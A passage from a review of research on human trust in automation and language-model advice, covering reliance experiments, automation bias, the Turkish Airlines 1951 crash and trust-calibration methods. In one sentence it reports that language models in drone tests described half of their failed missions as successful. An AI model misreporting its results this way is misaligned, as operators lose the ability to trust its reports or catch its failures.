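The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, they switched to the model's answer 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in two, and 61% if it had been wrong in all four. The last group rated the model's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but most of them followed it anyway. They could have done the opposite of what it advised, since an adviser that is always wrong about two-choice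 questions is as informative as one that is always right.

In the second experiment, another 128 students did the same without seeing the correct answers. They switched 90%, 88% and 89% of the time, so the model's record made no difference.

The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test. The researchers decided at random who would see the correct answers, which removed the possibility that the first two groups had simply differed. They also chose as the fifth question one that the student had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%, so anyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Among the students who conversed with the model, these proportions switched:

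| Model's record in the first four conversations | Students who saw correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong every time | 21% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance (p = 0.35), so it does not show that a bad record made the model more persuasive. The 67% is more worrying, because these students had correctly learned that the model had been reliable, and two-thirds of them then accepted its wrong answer. Their choice was understandable, since across the experiments 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Feedback had improved the students' calibration but had not taught them to recognise a wrong answer.

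Students who were not given the correct answers seemed to notice some of the model's errors. When they disagreed with the model in the early conversations, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet those who had resisted the wrong answers followed the model just as readily at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. Similarly, when a pilot overrules a pump recommendation and lands safely, the landing does not prove that the recommendation was wrong.

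For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited 386 adults online, some of whom acted as advisers. The others discussed their questions with one of these advisers or with GPT-5, and all of them saw the correct answers. They ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. The difference was there from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, 83% of those talking to GPT-5 switched to its answer, while 50% of those talking to a human adviser switched to the adviser's.

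This result is weaker evidence of a general preference for machines than it first appears. The researchers did not tell participants what kind of adviser they had, although 94% of those advised by the model guessed correctly. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had been told which answer to defend, and their typical message was about a quarter as long as the model's. An experienced captain would probably have done better than these advisers.

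Reliance on the model began high and fell when people saw it make mistakes. By the last conversation, 90% of people switched to its answer if it had always been right, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained". A good record may still increase reliance. The rise from 83% to 90% was not statistically significant, but the starting figure came mostly from conversations in which the model was right, and people accept true claims more readily. In a fairer comparison that the researchers made afterwards, agreement rose from 74% to 90%.

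Three of the four experiments, including both that tested people without feedback, used psychology students at one American university. The participants held five conversations in a single sitting, typically a minute or two each, and earned nothing extra for being right. The questions were puzzles, and the model's errors were deliberate and came with the most persuasive arguments it could produce. Pilots, by contrast, know their aircraft and have strong reasons to care about the answer, although people who rated their own knowledge of physics or logic highly were no harder to persuade. In one respect the experiments made learning unusually easy, because a model that is wrong every time is much easier to detect than one that is wrong once in a thousand times.

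Even immediate feedback on whether a system was right may not change how reliable people say it is. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used an AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each trial, participants learned whether the system had been right and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, their rating did not change.

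That looks like a failure to learn, but Biswas and colleagues warn that it may partly reflect rounding or changes too small to report. The rule they use as a benchmark makes this plausible:

new belief = (S × starting belief + successes) ÷ (S + successes + failures)

Here S is the number of observations the starting belief counts as. If someone starts at 80% with S equal to 10, one success raises the belief to 9 ÷ 11, or about 82%, which a person who thinks in round numbers would still report as 80%. One failure lowers it to 8 ÷ 11, or about 73%. Likewise, people in the experiment were more likely to change their number when the outcome was further from what they expected.

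After 500 successes, the same person's belief would be 99.6%, and one failure would lower it only to 99.4%. Someone who learned perfectly from experience would hardly react to a first failure after a long run of successes. The rule is sensible if the failure is isolated, but it leaves out what a pilot might learn from the details of the failure, such as that the system fails whenever ice blocks a particular sensor.

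### Failures too rare to encounter

Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses, and an operator uses it 500 times. If the failures are independent, the chance of seeing none is

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

If a system fails in 0.1% of uses, about 61% of operators who use it 500 times will see no failures. With 95% confidence, 500 uses without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%, which is six times the true rate.

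Hundreds of uses without a failure are weak evidence that a system is very safe rather than dangerous. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has a 61% chance of completing 500 uses without a failure, while one that fails once in 10,000 has a 95% chance. An operator who initially thought the two rates equally likely should, after 500 uses without a failure, consider the lower rate only about 1.6 times as likely as the higher one. Yet the operator may well feel sure by then that the system is safe.

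If a system fails on average once in 1,000 uses and an airline's 1,000 pilots each use it 500 times, then on average about 606 of them would see no failure, 304 would see exactly one, and 90 would see two or more. Their opinions of the system could differ sharply because of luck, although they all used the same equipment. The airline could estimate the failure rate quite closely, and much better than any one pilot could, because together the pilots would have about 500 failures in 500,000 uses.

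The airline's estimate would still depend on pilots noticing and reporting failures. If they notice only one failure in five, about 905 of the 1,000 will notice no failures at all. Even if they report everything they notice, the airline will count about 100 failures and estimate the rate at one in 5,000. A crew that watches less closely after a long period of reliable service will miss more failures, which makes the system look even safer.

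### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Some well-known experiments seem to show the opposite problem, that people give up on a system too readily after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which more than 2,300 participants predicted how well business students would do, or how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own, would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some had seen how the model's forecasts compared with the real outcomes, some had seen how the person's compared, and others had seen both or neither.

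The model was more accurate than people in every study, and on the airline task people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. But participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Most participants who saw both the model's forecasts and human forecasts saw the model do better. Even these participants were less likely to choose the model than those who had not seen its forecasts, and the difference was clear in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

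In the largest study, people who had seen none of the model's forecasts expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen its forecasts expected about 15. Its actual performance corresponded to 6. Seeing the forecasts made people's beliefs about the model more accurate but their decisions worse, because the bet depended on how the model compared with a person. Confidence in the model fell in all four studies that tested the effect of seeing it perform. Confidence in the human forecaster clearly fell in only one, although the human made larger errors. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot after a rough landing could make the same mistake by comparing it with a perfect landing instead of the pilot's own landings.

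Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from other people. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw a second estimate of 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the second estimate when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people. People showed the same preference when predicting song popularity and romantic attraction. In another experiment, 88% chose an algorithm's forecast over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own.

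The findings on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are easier to reconcile than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues, who reported appreciation, point out that their participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the earlier studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had not seen the model's forecasts also preferred the model or had no clear preference, while those who had seen it make errors were less likely to choose it. People's high opinion of their own judgement explains some of the remaining difference, since Logg and colleagues found a weaker preference for the algorithm when the alternative was the participant's own forecast.

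Both patterns appeared in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues. Participants initially followed the model more than they followed human advisers, but a mixed record then reduced their reliance on the model much more than their reliance on the humans. They agreed with the human advisers 51% of the time after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may expect a machine's past errors to recur because they think of machines as consistent. The human advisers may also have explained even their correct answers too poorly for a perfect record to increase agreement.

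Seeing an algorithm make an error does not always make people averse to using it. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, had 87 people make a series of forecasts with advice from an algorithm. They found no aversion immediately after an otherwise good algorithm gave one bad forecast, and people then used its advice more over time. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about plausible but false answers from language models. About 49% said such answers had not changed their trust, 20% said they trusted the models slightly less, and 31% said much less. These figures are self-reported, and some respondents seem to have lost trust only when the survey showed them an example.

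Profession may also matter. In *Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?*, 427 people predicted exchange rates or temperatures over nine days with the help of inaccurate algorithms. Engineers relied on the algorithms less over time. But experts can also reject good advice. Logg and colleagues tested 70 national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of people without that background. Pilots might resemble either group, so expertise alone may not bring their trust into line with a system's reliability.

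Later reviews suggest that aversion and appreciation depend on the task rather than reflecting a general attitude to machines. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than a person and do not feel that the task calls for personal treatment. On this account, pilots would readily accept a machine that holds altitude but might be warier of one that advises them about a sick passenger. MIT Sloan reports that the supporting analysis covered more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants, and gives sales forecasting as an example of a task where people favour AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers and found a slight average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the type of task and the name researchers had used for the system.

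Most users of a system that rarely fails have seen no errors, like the people Logg and colleagues studied. The few who see a failure may stop using the system, which can prolong their distrust. Research described in Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* found that people who do not act on a machine's advice often never learn whether it was right. In the imaginary airline, a pilot who switched the system off after two failures would learn nothing more about its reliability, while hundreds of colleagues would continue to use and trust it.

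### Which flight tasks give feedback

Jones and colleagues note that outside the laboratory, feedback may arrive late, reflect many causes at once, or never come. Flight tasks differ in the same ways:

| Task | What could reveal an error | When |
|---|---|---|
| Holding an altitude | Altimeters and altitude alerts | Within seconds |
| Transcribing a controller's instruction | The crew's own hearing, or the controller's correction when they read it back | Within seconds |
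| Landing automatically | The position and firmness of the touchdown | At once, but possibly too late to recover |
| Choosing a fuel pump | Fuel pressure or engine behaviour, if the error affects them | Minutes later, or never |
| Suggesting an altitude to save fuel | Fuel used, which also depends on wind and weight | After the flight |
| Choosing an airport after a fault | Little, because nobody sees how another choice would have turned out | Usually never |

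Altitude is the most favourable case, but the crew can detect an error only if their instrument does not share it. If the autopilot and the captain's altimeter use the same faulty pressure reading, they will agree while the aircraft flies at the wrong height. A system's own report of success is even weaker feedback. In the drone tests, language models reported half of the failed missions as successful.

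Pilots learn very little about how well a collision avoidance system such as TCAS works from using it. A pilot who obeys TCAS and passes the other aircraft safely cannot tell whether the two would have collided otherwise. Most pilots also receive too few TCAS instructions to build up a personal record of how well it works. The two pilots flying the Tupolev at Überlingen had no such record, so whatever trust they had in TCAS must have come from training, manuals and other people.

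A language model could make trust harder to judge by performing several of these tasks through the same screen. A crew might see it transcribe hundreds of radio instructions correctly, with a controller confirming each one, and then ask it about a fuel pump. That record shows that the model transcribes well but is almost no evidence that it understands fuel systems, and the crew may trust its advice about the pump anyway. The crew is also most likely to ask when they don't know which pump to select, which is when they are least able to judge the answer.

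## Complacency and automation bias in people who supervise machines

A pilot can judge a system's reliability correctly and still miss its failures. Suppose a captain believes, consistent with the service record, that an autothrottle fails about once in 100,000 flight hours. If the captain has gradually stopped looking at the airspeed, the first failure may go unnoticed until a warning sounds or the aircraft starts to shake. This is complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes call for. It differs from overtrust because the captain's trust matches the autothrottle's reliability.

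Overtrust is a mistaken attitude, while complacency is a lapse in behaviour. Overtrust probably makes complacency more likely, but either can occur without the other. A first officer who wrongly thinks an autothrottle cannot fail may still read out the speed on every approach because the airline requires it.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error when the automation is wrong. Pilots who shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning make an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong output. Pilots who overlook a fuel leak because no warning light came on make an error of omission. Complacency often leads to omissions, since people who have stopped looking depend on the system to alert them to trouble. People who do look can still make errors of commission if they believe the automation over instruments that contradict it. A complacent crew makes neither error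 as long as the equipment works, so its complacency can go unnoticed for years.

### The 1993 monitoring experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency's effects. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered by hand to keep a marker on target and managed the fuel, while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch themselves.

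For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high (it caught 87.5% of malfunctions) or low (56.25%). For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability caught about 33% of the malfunctions that it missed, compared with about 82% for those whose routine kept changing.

A steady level of performance, even a poor one, seems to have been enough to make people in the constant group stop noticing failures. A flawless record cannot explain this, because some of them had a routine that missed almost half of all malfunctions. In the other experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently and the routine's reliability made no difference. The problem was therefore competition for attention. This is a concern for aviation because a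 crew has the most other work during an approach, when it also has the least time to recover.

Malfunctions were far more frequent in the simulation than in an airliner, which should have helped participants stay alert. Parasuraman and colleagues also recorded which malfunctions participants detected, but not how often they looked at the gauges. One could argue that participants sensibly gave priority to steering and fuel, which they had to manage manually.

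### Professional pilots and false warnings

In *Automation Bias* (1998), the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, with Heers and Burdick, reported on 25 airline pilots who each flew a simulator alone. All were used to computerised cockpits. The automation made several mistakes without announcing them, such as loading a new altitude incorrectly. The pilots missed a little over half of these errors, although the displays showed the correct information.

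The simulator also produced a false engine fire message while the other engine indications stayed normal. Every pilot who received it eventually shut the engine down, although the pilots had said that such a message alone would not be enough to establish a fire. Afterwards, about two-thirds of them remembered at least one other sign of fire that the simulator had never shown. An airline relying on crews' own accounts would therefore have concluded that its pilots had checked the warning against other instruments.

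Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only in a post hoc analysis. A sense of responsibility may improve checking, or careful pilots may simply describe themselves as responsible.

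Shutting down an engine is a reasonable precaution if a fire is possible and the aircraft can fly safely on the other one, so that result might reflect caution. The missed altitude errors are harder to defend. The pilot study did not compare people with and without an automated aid, but an experiment with students did. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some students an aid and had others work from the gauges alone. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events, but students with it responded to only 59% of the same events when it failed to report them. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time, although they knew that the gauges were always right.

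The aid made these students worse at catching those events than they would have been without it. It could still have been worth having if it was right often enough and saved enough effort. But an airline that introduced such an aid could not estimate total detections by adding the aid's to those its pilots used to make, because the pilots would now make fewer.

### Training, experience and a second crew member

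Mosier and Skitka's later studies gave little reason to expect that training, experience or a second pilot would solve the problem. In an experiment with students published in 2000, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not omissions, probably because a trained person can question a recommendation but gets no prompt when the system misses something. Pairs of students made both kinds of error as often as students working alone.

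In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues repeated the test with professional crews. Two pilots did no better than one. Neither training about automation bias nor on-screen reminders to verify the automation had a detectable effect. Crews also reported remembering signs of fire that had never appeared.

Two independent watchers should miss far fewer errors than one. If each misses half, only a quarter will get past both. Crews showed no such gain, which suggests that both pilots tend to miss the same things. They see the same displays and have learned the same habits, and each may assume that the other is watching. Supervisors can fail together for much the same reasons as separately written versions of a program do.

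Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that both problems affect experts as well as beginners, that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training can still sometimes help, as the students' reduced errors of commission show. In their account, complacency and automation bias overlap, and attention is central to both. People may fail to look at the contradicting information, or look at it without taking it in.

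Evidence on how much expertise helps is clearer in medicine, where researchers have compared several levels of experience on one task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

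| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners, but still went wrong in more than half of those cases. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion. This can't be ruled out because the table does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images alone. According to the review, the figures should not be applied directly to practice, since the system was simulated. Still, experience made a large difference when the suggestions were wrong but little when they were right. If the automation works well during a trial run, an airline would learn almost nothing about which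 of its pilots could catch an error.

### Physicians advised by a language model

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether physicians trained in AI could resist wrong advice from a language model. The trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to phrase requests and how to evaluate the output critically.

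Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use ordinary medical resources and diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were unaltered for 22 physicians and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other 22. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the quality of the reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

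| Average score | Error-free advice | Partly wrong advice | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The difference in reasoning scores is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7 points). If the harm was confined to the three altered cases, it was about twice as large there as the averages suggest. About 70% of physicians in each group chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician, although they were free to ignore its advice.

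The trial's report attributes the lower scores to automation bias, but even a physician who recognised and discarded a wrong recommendation would have lacked the help that the other group received. A third group with no model would have shown how much of the difference came from being misled. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so the training may have helped considerably without removing the problem. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not make physicians' performance independent of the model's errors. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with 72 physicians.

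A trial with real patients was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's assistance. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and there was no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers took this as evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments.

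The two trials are compatible, because the second tested for a general change in the notes and included no planted errors. If the chatbot was usually right, its assessments would mostly have agreed with the physicians' own, and physicians could have accepted an occasional wrong one without changing the overall pattern. Working with real patients might also make physicians more careful than they are with written cases.

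### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 flying from Istanbul with 135 people aboard crashed while approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The first officer, who was new to airline flying, was at the controls. The captain was also acting as instructor, and a third pilot sat behind them to catch anything they missed. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) explains how an error in one instrument led to the crash.

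The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. At about 2,000 feet, the left one gave a height of −8 feet but did not register this reading as an error, so the autothrottle, which took its height from that altimeter, continued to use it. As the aircraft began its final descent with the flaps already extended, the autothrottle switched to a landing mode, which normally starts below 27 feet, and cut the engines to idle. The autopilot, which was using the correct height from the right altimeter, kept following the radio beam down towards the runway and raised the nose to maintain lift as the aircraft slowed.

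At first, the loss of power looked normal. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway late and kept it high, so the crew needed to descend and slow down at the same time, which requires idle thrust. The speed fell below the selected 144 knots at 750 feet and continued to drop. At 126 knots, the frame around the speed indication changed colour and began to flash, but the crew did not react. At 460 feet, the control column shook to warn that the wings were about to lose lift.

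The first officer pushed the control column and thrust levers forward at once. The captain then took over, which apparently interrupted this movement, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. The crew selected full thrust nine seconds after the first warning. By then the wings had stalled and the aircraft was about 350 feet above the ground, too low to recover. It hit a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway, killing nine people, including all three pilots.

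The Board blames the altimeter fault, the mishandled recovery and a "failure of monitoring" of the airspeed and the angle of the nose. It says the crew did not watch either closely for about 24 seconds before the warning. The pilots were still working through the landing checklist. Their airline required them to abandon the approach if they had not finished it by 1,000 feet. The third pilot was passing messages to and from the cabin crew. He had pointed out the altimeter fault earlier but mentioned the low speed only after the warning began.

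Sidney Dekker, a human-factors researcher who investigated the crew's actions for the Board, put more weight on the aircraft and the training. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), he argues that the crew knew about the faulty left altimeter and had good reason to think it harmless. They were using the right-hand autopilot and flight computer, which had their own altimeter. The pilots' manuals and training did not explain that the autothrottle still depended on the left one. The display read RETARD, which it also shows in another mode that would have been normal during a descent, and for 70 seconds the aircraft did what the crew wanted.

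After that, the crew had to notice that the aircraft had not stopped slowing down. Dekker cites research showing that people find it very hard to notice when something fails to happen, especially when a system has just behaved as they expected. The captain had nearly 11,000 hours on the 737, and the airline's training at least matched the industry standard. According to an account in the NZ Herald, the Board deleted or amended findings about the aircraft after an American team commented, and several safety experts thought the Board referred to Dekker's work too briefly.

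Both reports describe an error of omission, since the automation gave no fault warning and the pilots missed the problem. The accident is weaker evidence of complacency, because the flight record would look much the same whether the crew neglected the airspeed out of habit or because they were unusually busy for half a minute.

Boeing had also relied on pilots to notice such faults. In 2004, its safety board discussed two incidents in which negative altimeter readings had triggered the same landing mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It concluded that they were not a safety problem, partly because pilots would have enough warning to intervene. Turkish Airlines crews encountered similar faults twice shortly before the accident but did not report them because they could not reproduce them on the ground. Boeing could therefore learn little from its customers about how often pilots had to correct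 the autothrottle.

### The charge that complacency is only a label

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object to circular explanations and use complacency as their main example. An investigator might say that a crew missed a falling airspeed because the pilots were complacent, then cite the missed airspeed as evidence of complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel argue that such an explanation replaces one label with another without breaking the problem into parts that researchers can measure. They also argue that no evidence could prove it wrong, and that people readily extend it to situations for which it was never intended.

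Hindsight makes it more tempting to call the pilots complacent. Readers of accounts of flight 1951 know that the airspeed was the number to watch. The pilots were also dealing with flaps, a checklist, a trainee's instruction and a late turn towards the runway, and did not know which of these would matter. Dekker's report on the accident warns against asking why people failed to do something that makes sense only once the outcome is known.

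In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to this and related criticism by defending three other concepts that the critics had attacked: situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what will happen next), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure these through behaviour, physical signs such as heart rate, and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from how well people perform. Claims about these concepts can therefore be shown to be false.

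The reply answers the charge of circularity for trust, because a researcher can measure trust before anything goes wrong. It is a weaker answer for complacency, because a pilot's high trust rating one day would not show that the pilot checked too little the next. An experiment that counts only missed failures, as the one in 1993 did, is still open to the charge, because the missed failures are both the evidence of complacency and what complacency is meant to explain.

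Dekker and Hollnagel propose that researchers focus less on uncertain states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. Defining complacency as too little checking does this, if someone can say how much checking would have been enough.

### How often a supervisor should look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that researchers should compare how often people look at an automated system with how often an ideal supervisor would look. A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a supervisor looks at an instrument every T seconds, and each look costs c in time and attention. The system fails λ times per second on average, and every second that a failure continues unnoticed does harm k. Failures start at random moments, so on average a failure lasts half an interval before the next look. The average cost per second is then

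c/T + λ × k × T/2

Looking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when

T = √(2c ÷ (λ × k))

Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 hours, and one second of unnoticed failure is 2,000 times as bad as having to check the system once. The best interval between checks is then 60 seconds. If engineers make the system a hundred times more reliable, the best interval becomes only ten times longer, or ten minutes. A supervisor who knew about the improvement and checked a hundred times less often, once every 100 minutes, would be complacent despite having an accurate view of the system's reliability.

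An ideal supervisor would also miss some failures. If a failure becomes irreversible after D seconds and the supervisor looks every T seconds, where T is longer than D, the chance of missing it is

1 − D/T

Someone who checks an automated system once a minute will miss 60% of failures that allow 24 seconds to respond. Those misses would not be evidence of complacency if the stakes and the person's other work justified checking only once a minute. Checking that rarely is plainly unjustified during a landing approach, because a speed error can become fatal in less than half a minute, and pilots learn to scan their instruments every few seconds.

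The comparison can support either side of the dispute. If people look as often as the ideal supervisor would and still miss failures, complacency is the wrong explanation, and investigators should examine the display or the workload. If people look much less often, "complacency" describes a behavior that researchers measured before they knew the outcome.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey ran a version of this test in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). In a simulated process-control system, 24 people received automated diagnoses of faults. Before acting, they could open the information needed to verify each diagnosis, and the researchers recorded how much of it they opened. Participants generally checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more. Many who checked too little never followed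 a wrong diagnosis, so the study separates insufficient checking from the errors that can result, as Dekker and Hollnagel demanded.

This is good evidence that complacency exists as a measurable habit. However, the researchers judged participants against complete verification, which ignores the effort each check takes. Some participants may have stopped short because another look did not seem worth the effort, and under the model above, that would sometimes be the right choice. To determine when it was, the researchers would need to assign explicit values to the stakes and the effort of checking.

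The same test is not possible for flight 1951, because the cockpit had no device recording where the pilots looked. Investigators can establish that nobody corrected the speed for about 24 seconds, but not whether the pilots never looked at it or looked and failed to grasp that it was still falling. A more watchful crew might help in the first case, but advice to watch harder would do little in the second. Dekker criticises the manufacturer's recommendations after the accident for essentially telling pilots to watch harder while leaving the underlying single fault in place.

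### Loss of awareness and skill

People who only watch a system also tend to know less about what it is doing. A pilot who flies by hand feels the aircraft slow down and has to add thrust, so each correction provides information about the speed. With the autothrottle engaged, the pilot gets that information only by looking. Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a simulated navigation task. After an automated adviser failed, people who had left decisions entirely to it understood the situation less well and took longer to decide than people who had worked without it. The effect was smaller when people had shared decisions with the automation.

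Loss of awareness ends once a pilot has worked out what is happening, which may take seconds or minutes, but loss of skill builds up over months and lasts longer. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) summarises her argument that a monitor must be skilled, because an unskilled person would not know what to look for and would be useless when they had to take over. Yet the designer introduced the automation because it could do the job more reliably or cheaply than that person, who now has fewer chances to practise.

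The recovery attempt on flight 1951 shows how a rarely used skill might fade. European rules required pilots to practise responding to a stall warning when they qualified on an aircraft type, but not in the regular training that followed. The first officer, who had recently qualified, reacted immediately. The captain had probably not practised the response for many years, and after he took control, several seconds passed without full thrust. The Dutch Safety Board suggests that recent training may explain the first officer's quick reaction. A single case is not enough to confirm this, and having to take over in the middle of an emergency may also have slowed the captain.

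In aviation, automation may weaken thinking skills more than hand-flying skills. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were somewhat rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who reported that their minds wandered while the automation flew did worse on these tasks. The study compared pilots at one point in time, so it could not show that automation had caused the weakness.

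Stronger evidence of change over time came from medicine in 2025. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared only colonoscopies done without the system, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

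A fall of six percentage points in a few months is large, and chance alone would rarely produce it (p = 0.0089). But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer growths to find, or the doctors may have been busier. The doctors still performed the examinations themselves, while the AI marked suspicious areas on the screen. They were more like a pilot taking advice from a language model than one watching an autopilot. If advice alone can weaken a skill this quickly, flying manually would not be enough to preserve a pilot's skill.

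A crew that always asks a model to diagnose faults will get less practice at diagnosing them, and diagnosis resembles the skills that Casner and colleagues found weakest. As pilots lose skill, their checks of the model's diagnoses catch fewer errors and may take longer, so fewer checks are worth doing. Pilots who notice that their checks rarely find errors then have a reason to check less, which gives them even less practice.

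## Methods for bringing trust into line with reliability

Pilots whose checks rarely find errors are more likely to keep checking if something shows them which outputs to check. Researchers have tried displays, warnings, explanations, delays and training for this purpose. Many of these methods make people warier of correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

Suppose a method raises people's accuracy by G percentage points when the system is wrong and lowers it by H points when the system is right. The system is wrong in a share e of cases, and accepting a wrong output does R times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The method then does more good than harm when

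e × R × G > (1 − e) × H

Suppose a method leads people to reject 20 percentage points more of a system's wrong outputs, but also 10 points more of its right ones. If the system is wrong half the time and both mistakes are equally harmful, the method is worth using. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the method does more harm than good unless accepting a wrong output is at least about 500 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That may well be true for a fuel pump, but it was not true at Überlingen, where rejecting a correct instruction killed 71 people. The main experiments on these methods used systems that were wrong in a quarter to a half of cases, which makes caution look better than it would with a reliable system.

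### Showing the system's confidence

A pilot who knows only an aid's overall reliability has to treat every output alike. Displaying the aid's changing confidence could show the pilot when to be more careful, provided the confidence falls when the aid becomes less accurate.

The best test of this idea in aviation is McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, helped by a neural network that detected icing and advised on how to handle it. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a loss of control, but the recoveries are nearly opposite, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make things worse. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw its continually updated confidence. According to slides from the NDIA,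 an American defence-industry association, the display showed the current level and how it had changed over time.

Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated its accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. This is unusually good evidence because the participants were experienced pilots under time pressure and the researchers measured stalls as well as opinions.

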